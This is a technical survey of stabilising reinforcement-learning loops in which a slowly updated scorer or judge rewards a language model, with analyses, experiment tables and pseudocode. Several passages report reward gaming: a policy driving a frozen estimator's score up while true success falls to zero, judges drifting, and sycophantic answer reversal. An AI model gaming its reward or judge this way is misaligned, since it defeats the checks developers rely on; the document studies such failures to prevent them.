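A smaller learning rate also removes this instability. At g = −25, any η below about 0.077 is enough. Fellows and colleagues proved something similar for value learning, where a target network helps training eventually converge only if the step size does not decay towards zero. With a slow scorer, though, the feedback provider can keep learning other things at full speed.

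Periodic full copies are a poor substitute here. With g = −25, each copy multiplies the bias by −1.6 at H = 1, by about −16 at H = 10 and by almost −25 at H = 100. A longer interval gives the feedback provider more time to complete its overcorrection, which the program then installs all at once, so the swings are less frequent but much larger. No interval makes them die out.

The order of the updates also matters, as Lee recognises by analysing soft target updates both before and after the online update. The equations above average the feedback provider's newest weights into the scorer. If the scorer instead receives the weights from one update earlier, the swings at m = 0.9 grow by about 3% per update, and m must exceed about 0.94 for them to shrink. This could easily happen in a training system that passes weights between machines with a delay. The threshold for self-reinforcing drift is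 g = 1 in either order.

Work on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, independently supports the use of averaging to reduce oscillation. *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax* (Chavdarova, Pagliardini and colleagues, 2020) analyses a game in which one player adjusts θ to reduce θ × φ and the other adjusts φ to increase it. With ordinary simultaneous gradient steps, the players spiral away from the solution at zero, whatever the step size. At a step size of 0.3, their squared distance from it grows by 9% per step. The Lookahead method takes a few such steps, moves most of the way back towards the starting point, and continues from there. If it takes two steps and then moves three quarters of the way back, the squared distance shrinks by about 2% per cycle. But Lookahead moves the players themselves back, whereas a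 scorer update leaves the online model where it is. The result therefore shows that averaging can stop a rotation, but does not establish that a lagging scorer will stop every rotation between a policy and a judge.

### Finding out which kind of loop it is

In the model, the feedback provider's bias settles at g × s if the scorer stays frozen, so a developer could estimate g directly. The developer would add a known bias to a frozen scorer, say one extra point for bullet points, and train the feedback provider against it. Before and after training, the feedback provider would grade matched answers with and without bullet points. The change in the gap between those grades, divided by the added bias, estimates g. With one point added, we would expect drift if the gap rose by 1.2 points, recovery if it rose by 0.5, and overcorrection if it fell by a large amount. The estimate applies only to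 the bias tested, since a feedback provider may have g = 0.3 for bullet points and 1.5 for confident wording.

The project write-up *value dynamics* offers some evidence that early measurements of this sort are informative. It fine-tuned two small language models to have a trait, such as a preference for risky gambles, and put them through rounds of selection. In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. How much the trait changed depended mainly on how much the candidate answers differed in it and how strongly the judge's preferences correlated with it. Measurements from the first round predicted the trait's final value with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change.

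Most of the remaining error came from changes in the correlation during the run. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, these changes sent some runs up and others down. A single estimate of g at the start is therefore useful for choosing a remedy, but it is not reliable throughout a long run.

### What the linear model leaves out

The model treats g as constant, although training can change it. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyses a case in which the growth stops by itself. A model answers each unlabelled problem several times and is rewarded for answers that match the majority, so its current weights supply the reward, as at m = 0. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, a small push towards one answer can spread to all of them. With two possible answers and three samples per problem, the push grows while each answer's probability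 is between 0.21 and 0.79. Training also makes the model more confident on each problem, and once the probabilities leave that range, the push shrinks.

The outcome depends on how much the push grows before then. Adding problems slows the rise in confidence on each one but not the growth of the push. In one simulated setting, accuracy usually stayed near its starting level of 80% when there were fewer than about 536 problems. With more, the model usually ended up giving the same answer to every problem, and accuracy fell to 50% while the reward rose to almost 1.

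If drift has a limited growth phase like this, delaying it can work as well as removing it. Suppose g stays at 1.2 for 350 updates and then falls below 1. In those updates the bias doubles ten times at m = 0 but does not double at m = 0.99. This works only if the slow scorer does not lengthen the growth phase by a similar factor. It might do so if the rise in confidence also depends on the scorer.

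A real network also has many biases that affect one another. Ding trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits and added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced. The bonus stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but another shared pattern took over and accuracy still fell to chance. Even a network whose initial answers implied no growth collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

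The equations also leave out quality. *Alignment Tampering (2026)* repeatedly retrained a reward model on new outputs that GPT-4.1 had ranked. In the early rounds, bias rose quickly towards its maximum. By the fifth round it was rising more slowly, but so was the model's win rate in comparisons, because bias and quality were strongly correlated. A remedy that reduces f and s may therefore also reduce quality somewhat.

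Finally, some drift does not come from changes in the scorer. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) reports training a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs, with unit tests as the reward. In one condition, the same small set of trainable parameters also learned to repair failed programs and, with a much lower weight, to choose the better of two. Between the first and sixth iterations, the pass rate on the training problems rose from 59.3% to 69.6%, while single-attempt accuracy on a separate benchmark fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. After five iterations, a standard measure of distance from the original model's output distribution was about 34 times as high as with unit-test training alone. The drop in accuracy is weak evidence, because the benchmark has only 164 problems and each condition had one seed. The increase in distance is much clearer,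 and a slow scorer could not have prevented it, because the unit tests never changed.

Drift can also accumulate outside the weights. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that store their past answers with self-assigned grades and reuse them on later tasks. Wrong answers with inflated grades gain influence even though the model's weights stay fixed. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that a second grader whose errors repeat the first one's cannot correct the grades at any step size. A lagging copy of the model is likely to repeat its errors, since all the copy's weights come from earlier versions of that model.

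### Sarr's judge-policy experiment

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) tests slower judge updates in a setting small enough to measure exactly. Each output is four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, so there are 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality hidden from the judge. The policy and the judge are separate small recurrent networks. Sarr first trained the judge until its scores partly agreed with true quality, then trained the two networks together, with the judge learning from the policy's outputs.

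The program can go through all 4,096 outputs, so it can calculate the policy's expected quality without sampling error. It also calculates judge alignment, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. Sarr ran the baseline with five random seeds. Quality rose in the first iteration and then hardly changed, with one seed stuck far below the rest. Judge alignment fell, and by the third iteration the policy produced nearly the same output every time, but the judge's average score for those outputs kept rising. This looks like self-reinforcing drift rather than overcorrection.

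| Condition | Final quality | Judge alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Several judges, scores averaged | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge periodically reset | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Judge updated every 10 policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, plus correction from held-out labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Judge anchored to true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

The last condition uses the hidden quality values during training, so Sarr treats it as an upper bound rather than a practical method. It shows that the policy could have gone well beyond the baseline's plateau with a better judge. Correction from a small set of true labels added 0.065 to the quality reached with slow updates alone. (External anchors for language models are a larger subject, which comes up again with the ways that lagging scorers fail.)

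Sarr attributes the gain from slow updates to the policy having more time to explore before the judge drifts. That is probably part of the explanation, but a frozen judge gives the policy unlimited time and scored only 1.610, even though its alignment was higher than the slow judge's (0.718 against 0.674). Either the occasional updates helped in some other way, or much of the difference is due to chance. The slow judge may have become better at ranking the outputs the policy was actually producing, an improvement that would barely change an average over all 4,096 outputs.

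The size of the gain is also uncertain. Sarr tried intervals of 2, 5 and 10 policy updates and reported the best. Averaging several judges raised quality to 1.747, mainly by eliminating the one bad seed, and did not improve on what the other seeds reached. If slow updates also eliminated the bad seed, that could account for about half of their advantage over the baseline.

More importantly for the choice of m, this experiment tests a judge that is trained less often, not a copy that lags behind another model. Sarr's judge is itself the network that learns, and over 1,000 policy updates the slow condition trains it for 100 steps instead of 1,000. A moving-average scorer, like the one Ji and colleagues use, follows an online model that keeps learning at every step. At m = 0.9 the scorer lags by only about nine updates, so over 1,000 updates it takes on nearly all of that learning, including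 any drift.

Sarr's result therefore supports slowing the judge's learning, but provides little evidence on whether a scorer should lag behind a judge that learns at full speed. Two more runs in the same small world would help separate these two effects. In the first, the judge would train after every policy update, as in the baseline, but the policy's rewards would come from a scorer whose weights are a moving average of the judge's. The second would extend the slow condition until its judge had taken as many training steps as the baseline judge. If its alignment then fell to about 0.45, the longer interval would only have delayed the drift.

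## Choosing which model the scorer follows and which models learn

Anyone who trains models with a slowly updated scorer has to decide which models receive gradients and where the scorer's weights come from. Sarr's slow judge learned from its own training data, while the caption grader in Ji and colleagues' system only receives averaged weights from another model. Published systems combine these two choices in at least five ways, and the critique loop suggests a sixth.

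| Design | What receives gradients | Weights that produce the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scorer | Policy, feedback provider or both | Never change |
| Shared weights | One model that answers and judges | That model's current weights |
| Interleaved training | Policy and judge, in turns of a few steps | Change with the judge's own training |
| Alternating phases | One model at a time, in long turns | Fixed for the length of a phase |
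| Scorer trails the policy | Policy | Moving average of the policy |
| Scorer trails the feedback provider | Feedback provider, possibly also the policy | Moving average of the feedback provider |

Designs that use shared weights or interleaved training have no separate scorer in the sense used so far, because the network that grades also receives gradients.

### A fixed scorer, in whole or in part

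A fixed scorer gives the policy a stationary objective, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes. It is also the easiest design to debug, because scores from different points in the run are comparable.

How long a fixed scorer stays usable varies widely. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the judge was calibrated before reinforcement learning, so that its stated probability of an answer being correct roughly matched the actual frequency. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy then trained on the judge's scores for 100 steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to get more reward on average than its accuracy justified.

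*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) went to the other extreme and used a frozen network to estimate the policy's chance of success at a number puzzle. Between iterations 250 and 1,500, the estimated log-odds of success for the training batch rose from about 3 to over 80, while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Refitting the network after every policy update prevented this, but training it for longer beforehand did not.

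Gradients probably explain much of the difference. In the puzzle experiment, the policy's gradient passed through the estimator, which gave the optimiser the exact direction that would raise the score. GRPO on text can find a scorer's mistakes only by sampling outputs that the scorer misjudges, which should take longer. A short GRPO run with a well-calibrated judge may end before the fixed scorer becomes a problem.

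A judge with fixed weights can still apply a standard that shifts during training. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) trained a model to generate pictures of people wearing given clothes, with a rubric judge as the reward. The judge marked 14% of rubric items as failed early in training, 3% at the reward's peak around iteration 40, and 19% by the end. The paper concludes that the same judge gave different verdicts on outputs of similar quality at different times. If the judge's weights stayed the same, the pictures or the rubrics must have changed in ways that affected the verdicts more than the pictures' quality.

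Another option is to freeze only part of the evaluation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, train a judge that compares two answers. The judge writes its own criteria, decides which answer is better on each, and then names an overall winner. If the reward depends only on the overall winner, the judge can choose a winner on superficial grounds and adjust its verdicts on the criteria to match.

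To prevent this, they first train a small separate model, the probe, to compare two answers on a single criterion. The probe never sees the other criteria or the judge's final choice, and it stays frozen during reinforcement learning. Part of the judge's reward is the share of its criterion verdicts that match the probe's.

On held-out comparisons with human feedback, training on the overall winner alone raised the accuracy of the final choice from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of the criterion verdicts from 58.6% to 54.3%. The full method reached 76.7% on the final choice and 65.8% on the criterion verdicts. Without the probe's reward, criterion accuracy was 56.5%, so the probe accounts for most of the improvement in criterion accuracy.

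Chen and colleagues froze the probe so that it and the judge could not adapt to each other, but their ablations do not include a probe that keeps learning. The ablations do show that a small frozen model is enough when its task is narrow, since a trained 4-billion-parameter probe led to a better judge than an untrained 32-billion-parameter one. In a critique loop, a developer could freeze a checker for a few concrete properties, such as whether the revision still answers the question, and keep updating the rest of the scorer.

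### One set of weights that answers and judges

Sharing weights saves the memory that a second model would need, but the judge can then drift in the way Chen and Pan measured. The published systems differ mainly in how they keep the judge's scores reliable.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, train one model on a mixture of three tasks:

- For mathematics and coding problems, the reward comes from an answer key or a program check.
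- For preference data, the model scores several answers whose correct order is known. Its reward is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs it orders correctly minus the number it gets wrong, divided by the number of pairs. With four answers there are six pairs, so one mistake gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.
- For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight answers, then reads them all in one prompt and scores them. These scores are the rewards for the answers.

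The first 100 steps leave out the open-ended instructions, so the model learns to judge before its judgments count.

Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, to 44.8, compared with 42.2 for a policy trained with a separate frozen judge. The average on mathematics benchmarks was 35.7, against 32.7 for the baseline. With Qwen3-8B, the mathematics averages were almost equal, at 39.6 and 39.8. URPO also trains the policy itself on the preference data, which the baseline gives only to the separate judge, so some of the gain may come from this extra training task.

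The model also became a good judge, scoring 85.15 on RewardBench against 83.55 for the separate judge. The 85.15 comes from a run without open-ended instructions, in which the model never rewarded itself, so self-judging can't explain it. Preference data mattered a lot in the ablation. A run with self-rewarding and reasoning problems but no preference data scored only 62.39, not far above the untrained model's 57.22. Lu and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards alone are not enough to produce a reliable judge, at least from a base model.

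*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside labels. Its model writes four answers and compares every pair four times, with the order swapped in half of the comparisons. An answer's reward is essentially the share of its comparisons that it wins. The same model also learns from its verdicts, each of which earns +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. After a few dozen training steps, Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 52.4% to 59.9%.

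That is a large gain for so little training, but the judge's reward measures consistency rather than correctness. A judge that always prefers the more confident answer produces a perfectly consistent ranking and earns full reward. Ou and colleagues block one well-known shortcut by ignoring comparisons between answers whose lengths differ by more than about 20%, and by paying more when the shorter answer wins. Other shortcuts remain open. (Some label-free methods for reasoning problems use agreement as a reward in a similar way, and the later section on slow teachers discusses them.)

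Neither paper compares using the model's current weights as the judge with using a slowly updated copy. This would be easy to try in SERL by using a moving average of the model's weights to compute the pairwise verdicts that reward the answers, and changing nothing else.

### Separate models that learn in short turns

A second model lets the policy and the judge learn at different rates and from different rewards. In *RL Tango* (2025), the policy solves mathematics problems step by step. A verifier marks each step as correct or incorrect and gives an overall verdict. The policy's reward combines the answer key with the verifier's step marks. The verifier earns its reward when its overall verdict agrees with the answer key, so it learns to mark steps without step labels.

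The verifier trains alone for the first 40 steps, then receives one update for every three policy updates. The weight on its step marks decays from 0.1 to 0.001, so the policy relies increasingly on the answer key.

With GRPO, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% when the policy learned from the answer key alone. The policy reached the baseline's 200-step accuracy in 60 of its own steps, but this count excludes the compute used to train and run the verifier.

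Training the verifier against an answer key was not enough to make it stable. Early on, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to call every solution wrong. The fix was to weight right and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency. If 10 solutions in a batch are right and 90 are wrong, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one. Without this weighting, a scorer that slowly followed the verifier would eventually have learned the same behavior.

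*RL Tango* also tested a fixed verifier on a simpler task, joining the last letters of words. The policy made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended with lower accuracy than the baseline. It started to improve only as the weight shifted to the answer key. This result shows the risk of freezing a bad judge, but it is little evidence about freezing a good one. The verifier in the main experiments also started out weak, but it could improve because its errors were corrected using the answer key. In a loop that grades essays, human preference labels would have to provide that correction.

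This design requires storing two sets of gradients and optimiser states. With a common mixed-precision set-up, training an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 128 GB for weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a copy used only for scoring takes about 16 GB.

### Long phases with one side fixed

If both models are updated every few steps, each has to learn while the other keeps changing. The alternative is to train one for a long phase while the other stays fixed, then swap. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, apply this to two 8-billion-parameter models, a rubric writer and a judge that uses the rubrics to choose between two answers. Both earn a reward when the choice matches a preference label. In the judge's phase, the fixed rubric writer produces one rubric per example, which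 is then reused. In the rubric writer's phase, the judge stays fixed. The two models supply rewards to a policy only after this training.

Their argument for training the judge first concerns noise in the gradient. Suppose the judge chooses correctly with probability p(r) when it uses rubric r. With the rubric held fixed, the variance of the judge's gradient estimate is

p(r) × (1 − p(r)) × ‖u_j‖²

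where u_j is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct choice. The rubric writer's estimate has a similar term plus another one:

average of p(r) × (1 − p(r)) × ‖u_r‖² + variance of p(r) × u_r

Here u_r is the gradient of the rubric's log-probability. The extra term arises because different rubrics give the judge different chances of success.

For example, suppose two equally likely rubrics have p = 0.9 and p = 0.5, with u_r = +1 for the first and −1 for the second. The first term is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17. The second is the variance of 0.9 and −0.5, or 0.49. The rubric writer's total is therefore 0.66, compared with an average of 0.17 for a judge with gradients of length 1. Training the rubric writer first would mean starting with the noisier job.

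The theorem leaves out an important step in GRPO, though, which is subtracting the group's mean reward. In this example the mean is 0.7, and subtracting it reduces the rubric writer's variance from 0.66 to 0.17. The theorem also compares the noise in two separate phases rather than comparing alternating phases with simultaneous training, so it supports the order of the phases better than it supports having phases.

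In Xu and colleagues' experiment, training the judge first gave an average of 74.8 over ten benchmark scores, and training the rubric writer first gave 72.4. About 70% of that difference comes from one test of precise instruction following, where the score fell from 41.9 to 24.4. When each system took a majority vote over five judgments, the averages were 76.2 and 74.9. The order probably matters, but Xu and colleagues don't report a run that updates both models simultaneously, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to alternate.

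*EvoLM* (2026) alternates between training the policy and training a rubric writer, while a third model, the judge, stays fixed. The rubric writer earns a reward when its criteria lead the judge to rank a pair of answers correctly. The pairs come from the policy's outputs, and some pair a current answer with an earlier one. The policy's reward still changes, because each new version of the rubric writer changes the criteria the judge applies.

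A conference abstract of the same work, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, reports an average of 69.5 over twelve benchmarks for alternating training and 68.4 to 68.7 for training the two models one after the other. The difference is small, and even a judge with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 70.0. The abstract's explanation is that good rubrics contain most of the solution, so the judge only has to make a simple check. If so, many training loops may not need a scorer that improves, as long as something else improves the criteria.

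The method's weak point is how the program decides which answer in a pair is better. In Ji and colleagues' adaptation, the program treats the current policy's captions as better than those from 50 policy updates earlier. If the policy has started to get worse, the rubric writer learns to reward the worse captions.

### A scorer that trails the policy

Ji and colleagues' own system, MoCo Rubric, trains only the policy. Its rubric writer and judge are one slow copy of the policy with two different prompts. Training has two stages, and a single image goes through the second like this:

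1. Before reinforcement learning, one 8-billion-parameter vision-language model learns all three roles from 20,000 examples written by GPT-5.5. Half are captions, a quarter are rubrics and a quarter are judgments. The policy and the slow copy both start from the resulting weights.
2. The policy writes 16 captions for the image.
3. The slow copy receives the image, two reference captions and 4 of the 16 captions, chosen at random. It writes a rubric meant to separate good captions from bad ones, and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3.
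4. The slow copy, now prompted as a judge, applies the rubric to all 16 captions. It sees the text of each caption but not the image.
5. GRPO updates the policy with the resulting rewards. The slow copy receives no gradients.
6. The program mixes 1% of the policy's new weights into the slow copy.

The rubric responds immediately to the current captions, because the rubric writer receives four of them as input, and it also changes slowly as the writer's weights are updated. The image and the reference captions provide some outside evidence that training cannot alter. The judge receives this evidence only through the rubric, so if the rubric lists four cars and the image shows five, the judge cannot detect the error.

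Ji and colleagues measured how often a language model preferred each system's captions to those of the original Qwen3-VL-8B. Across five benchmarks, MoCo Rubric won 72.83% of comparisons. RubiCap, in which large proprietary models write and apply fixed rubrics, won 69.93%. Ji and colleagues' adaptation of EvoLM won 56.03%, and the model after the first stage alone won 52.74%.

The comparison with EvoLM is a little unfair to EvoLM. Both systems had 600 updates, but EvoLM split them between two roles, so its policy received only 300. The comparison with RubiCap is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote RubiCap's rubrics and also evaluated the captions, which if anything should have favoured RubiCap. When GPT-5.6 Sol evaluated the captions instead, MoCo Rubric's lead over RubiCap grew from 2.9 to 6.6 percentage points.

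Another test, which is harder to do well on through style alone, asked a fixed text-only model to answer questions about images using only the captions. MoCo Rubric averaged 67.17, RubiCap 66.31 and the original model 63.18. The slow copy therefore seems to have done at least as well as much larger outside judges, though its lead on this test was modest.

For choosing a scorer, the ablations are more useful than the comparison with other systems. They report the average win rate on two of the benchmarks. Each role had its own fine-tuned model in the separate-start column, while one model had learned all three roles in the shared-start column.

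| Rubric writer and judge | Separate start | Shared start |
|---|---|---|
| Both frozen | 69.22% | 66.61% |
| Both copied in full after every update | Not tested | 68.73% |
| Both averaged, m = 0.99 | 63.43% | 72.14% |
| Only the rubric writer averaged | Not tested | 69.07% |
| Only the judge averaged | Not tested | 65.84% |

With a shared start, the moving average beat full copying by 3.4 points and frozen roles by 5.5. But frozen roles do better with a separate start, so a developer who wanted frozen roles would choose that. The moving average beats that option by 2.9 points.

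Each figure comes from about 1,000 comparisons, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. That excludes variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The difference between 65.84% and 66.61% is therefore too small to show that averaging the judge alone does harm, but it does suggest that most of the benefit came through the rubric writer. This may be because only the rubric writer receives the image. Learning to describe images could help a model pick out details for a rubric but do little for a model that only compares texts. Averaging both roles did better than averaging the rubric writer alone, perhaps because a judge with the same weights as the rubric writer applies the criteria as intended.

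These results all come from one captioning task, and language models judged the captions. Those evaluators agreed with human preferences on 83% to 86% of 500 test pairs, but the pairs compared a small model with GPT-5.6, and agreement may be lower when two captions are closer in quality. The evaluated caption also always came first, which could raise or lower every system's win rate if the evaluator favours a position. The results may not carry over to tasks such as writing persuasive essays, because a policy that learns to write them may not improve at anything a judge needs, whereas one that gets better at describing images is plausibly getting better at part of the rubric writer's job.

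### Why averaging weights needs a shared starting point

The moving average gave the table's best result with a shared start and its worst with a separate one. This can happen for two reasons.

The first is that different weights can represent the same function, and the average of two such sets may represent something else entirely. Take a tiny network with two hidden units:

f(x) = a × max(0, p × x) + b × max(0, q × x)

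With p = 1, a = 1, q = −1 and b = −1, the network returns x for every input. Swapping the two units gives p = −1, a = −1, q = 1 and b = 1, and the network still returns x. But if we average the two sets of weights, every weight is zero, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input. A large network has very many of these interchangeable arrangements, and two networks trained from different random starting weights will almost never have the same one. But copies of one model that train for a moderate time usually stay close enough for averaging to work.

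A mismatch this severe is unlikely in Ji and colleagues' experiment, because the separately trained roles all came from the same pretrained model. The second reason probably matters more there. After s updates, the scorer's starting weights make up a fraction m^s of the average, which is 0.24% after 600 updates at m = 0.99. By then, the scorer has lost almost everything the rubric writer and the judge learned in their own fine-tuning, because its weights come almost entirely from a policy that had learned only to write captions. When the roles started from the same fine-tuned model, the policy had also learned to write rubrics and to judge, so averaging its weights into the scorer could preserve those skills as long as reinforcement learning did not erode them.

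The online model must therefore be able to score answers itself. This is easy to check before training by giving it the grading prompt and a set of answers of known quality. A scorer also cannot follow a model from another family or of another size, because the two models' weights do not correspond.

### A scorer that trails the feedback provider

In the critique loop, the scorer could follow the feedback provider instead of the policy. No published system appears to do exactly this, so the design below combines parts of closely related systems.

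Ji and colleagues use the moving average, though theirs follows the policy. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic through revisions, on the task of detecting sarcasm in posts that combine text and an image. The critic writes feedback on a draft, and a frozen model revises the draft. The critic, trained with GRPO, earns a reward if the revision is verifiably better. It also scores the draft, and earns more for scoring correct drafts high and wrong ones low. The same weights therefore learn both to criticise and to grade, and both rewards depend on known answers.

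The pseudocode below combines these ideas. The policy stays frozen to keep the example simple.

```
F = load(shared_checkpoint)   # feedback provider: can criticise and grade
S = copy(F)                   # scorer: never receives gradients
P = load(policy_checkpoint)   # policy: frozen here
updates = 0

for each prompt x:
    # Write critiques and try them out
    y0        = P.answer(x)
    critiques = [F.criticise(x, y0) for i in 1..N]
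    revisions = [P.revise(x, y0, c) for c in critiques]

    # Score the whole group with one version of S
    with no_gradients:
        base  = S.grade(x, y0)
        gains = [S.grade(x, y) - base for y in revisions]

    # Practise grading on an answer whose quality is known
    (q, z, label) = next_labelled_answer()
    grades   = [F.grade(q, z) for i in 1..N]
    accuracy = [-abs(g - label) for g in grades]

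    # Update F on both tasks
    F = grpo_update(F, [(critiques, normalise(gains)),
                        (grades,    normalise(accuracy))])
    updates = updates + 1

    # Let S follow F
    if updates mod H == 0:
        for every weight w:
            S[w] = m * S[w] + (1 - m) * F[w]
```

The function "normalise" computes GRPO's advantages, and should return zeros if all the values in a group are equal.

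The scorer sees the prompt and the answer, but never the critique. Otherwise the feedback provider could raise its reward by writing critiques that persuade the scorer that the revision is better. The provider can still ask for revisions that the scorer overrates, such as ones with bullet points.

The labelled grading task is the most important part to keep. Without it, nothing in the feedback provider's training rewards good grading, even though the scorer's weights still follow the feedback provider's. In the two-variable model of bias, grading practice should lower g, but only for biases that the labelled answers reveal.

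The gain is also zero both when a critique leaves a good answer alone and when it fails to improve a bad one, a difference that matters to a feedback provider. *ReCrit* (2026) separates these cases in training a policy to respond to criticism of its scientific answers. An automatic judge marks the answers before and after the criticism as correct or incorrect, which gives four outcomes, each with its own reward weight. In one of these, called sycophancy, the model gives up a correct answer under criticism. In the critique loop, GRPO compares only critiques of the same first answer, so a fixed bonus for all critiques of good answers would cancel out. A developer would need to reward something that differs among those critiques, such as an explicit statement that no change is needed.

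Having the scorer follow the feedback provider rather than the policy has a clear advantage when criticising and grading draw on the same skills. Both require finding faults, and the labelled examples train grading directly. This design also keeps the policy's biases out of the scorer. A judge made from the policy's recent weights may favour answers that sound like the policy's, and each policy update could strengthen that preference. However, the feedback provider trains on the scorer's rewards, and the scorer is then updated towards the feedback provider's weights, so the loop between them is just as closed as in MoCo Rubric.

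The policy may also need to learn, since a frozen policy can improve its answers only by revising them. It could train on the scorer's grades in a separate phase, with the feedback provider and the scorer fixed. If the policy changed during the feedback provider's phase, a critique's gain could rise because the policy had become better at revising. Training should probably cover grading first, then critiques, then the policy. URPO and RL Tango both train the judging side before relying on it, and Xu and colleagues' ablation gives some direct evidence for doing so.

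The main reason to prefer a simpler design is that this one has so many parts. A developer should first run the same loop with m = 1, which keeps the scorer fixed and requires no other code changes. If the fixed scorer still ranks new revisions correctly at the end of the run, there is little reason to make it follow another model.

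## Setting how fast the scorer follows

If a fixed scorer stops ranking new answers correctly, the developer has to decide how quickly its replacement should follow the online model. The momentum coefficient m and the synchronisation interval H together set this speed, and it is easy to pick a combination that leaves the scorer almost unchanged for a whole run.

### How long old weights last

With H = 1, the newest online weights enter the scorer with a share of 1 − m. Each later update multiplies that share by m, so online weights from k updates ago have a share of

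(1 − m) × mᵏ

After s updates, the scorer's starting weights keep a share of mˢ. A share halves after

ln 0.5 / ln m

updates, which is the half-life. If the online model moves by the same amount v at every update, the gap between the two models settles where gap = m × (gap + v). Solving this gives a lag of m/(1 − m) updates.

| m | Half-life (updates) | Steady lag (updates) | Starting weights left after 600 updates |
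|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 99 | 0.2% |
| 0.995 | 138 | 199 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 999 | 55% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 9,999 | 94% |

The last column gives a reason to choose m to suit the length of the run. At m = 0.999, the starting weights still make up more than half of the scorer after a run of 600 updates. If the online model moves steadily, the scorer's lag at the end is 451 updates, not the 999 it would approach in a much longer run, and the scorer has covered only a quarter of the distance the online model has. A developer who borrows 0.999 from image recognition, where runs can last hundreds of thousands of updates, may get a nearly frozen scorer.

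Whether the lag should grow with the length of the run depends on which instability the developer is worried about. In the two-bias model with g = 1.2, the bias at m = 0.99 roughly triples over 600 updates but grows about 50,000-fold over 6,000. Raising m to 0.999 brings the growth over the longer run back to about a tripling. To damp overcorrection, the scorer only has to respond more slowly than the feedback provider reverses itself, so a value of m that damps the swings in a short run will also damp them in a long one.

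With a longer interval, the lag just after a scorer update is mH/(1 − m) online updates, and it averages (H − 1)/2 more between scorer updates. Changing H from 1 to 10 while leaving m alone therefore makes the lag about ten times as long. To keep the lag after each scorer update at L online updates, set

m = L / (L + H)

For L = 99 this gives 0.99 at H = 1, 0.952 at H = 5 and 0.832 at H = 20.

Changing the batch size requires a similar correction. The rule in *How to Scale Your EMA* (2023) is to raise m to the power κ when the batch becomes κ times as large, because one update then replaces κ of the earlier ones. If the batch doubles, an m of 0.99 becomes about 0.98.

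### Averaging and copying at the same lag

Making a full copy every 199 updates gives the scorer the same average lag as m = 0.99 but moves it in large jumps. These jumps matter when there is a temporary fault.

Suppose the online model's grading goes wrong for five updates and then recovers. The moving average takes on at most 4.9% of the faulty weights, and that share halves every 69 updates. A full copy has only a 5 in 199 chance of picking up the faulty weights, but if it does, the scorer uses them for the next 199 updates. Averaged over many faults, the exposure is the same, but the moving average spreads it over many slightly wrong rewards instead of concentrating it in fewer, badly wrong ones. Slight errors are usually safer with GRPO because they seldom change which answers in a group score highest.

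Copying has some advantages over averaging. The scorer is always a checkpoint from training, so evaluating that checkpoint also evaluates the scorer. Copying also drops old weights completely. With H = 199, the scorer's weights are never more than 198 updates old, whereas at m = 0.99 about 37% of the average comes from weights at least 100 updates old.

### The bound on the lag and the noise factor

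The steady-lag formula assumes constant speed in a straight line. The bound of mHδ/(1 − m) that Ji and colleagues prove needs only a limit of δ on the size of each online update. Starting from a gap of zero, the gap after s scorer updates is at most

Hδ × (m + m² + … + mˢ) = mHδ(1 − mˢ) / (1 − m)

As s grows, this approaches the full bound.

The gap reaches this limit only if every update is as large as possible and points the same way. If the updates were pure noise in independent directions, the typical gap at m = 0.99 and H = 1 would be about 7 times the size of one update, instead of 99 times, according to the formulas in the paper's appendix. A measured gap near the limit is therefore a sign that training has been pushing the weights in a consistent direction.

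The second result concerns how much noise gets into the scorer. Each movement of the scorer is a weighted sum of the online model's past movements, with weights 1 − m, (1 − m)m, (1 − m)m² and so on. These add up to 1, so steady drift passes through in full. For independent noise, the variance is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights:

(1 − m)² × (1 + m² + m⁴ + …) = (1 − m) / (1 + m)

At m = 0.99 this factor is 1/199, so the random part of each scorer movement is about 14 times smaller than with full copying at the same H. *Muon-RT* (Das, Verma and Mishra, 2026) derives the same factor for a language model that trains against a slow copy of itself.

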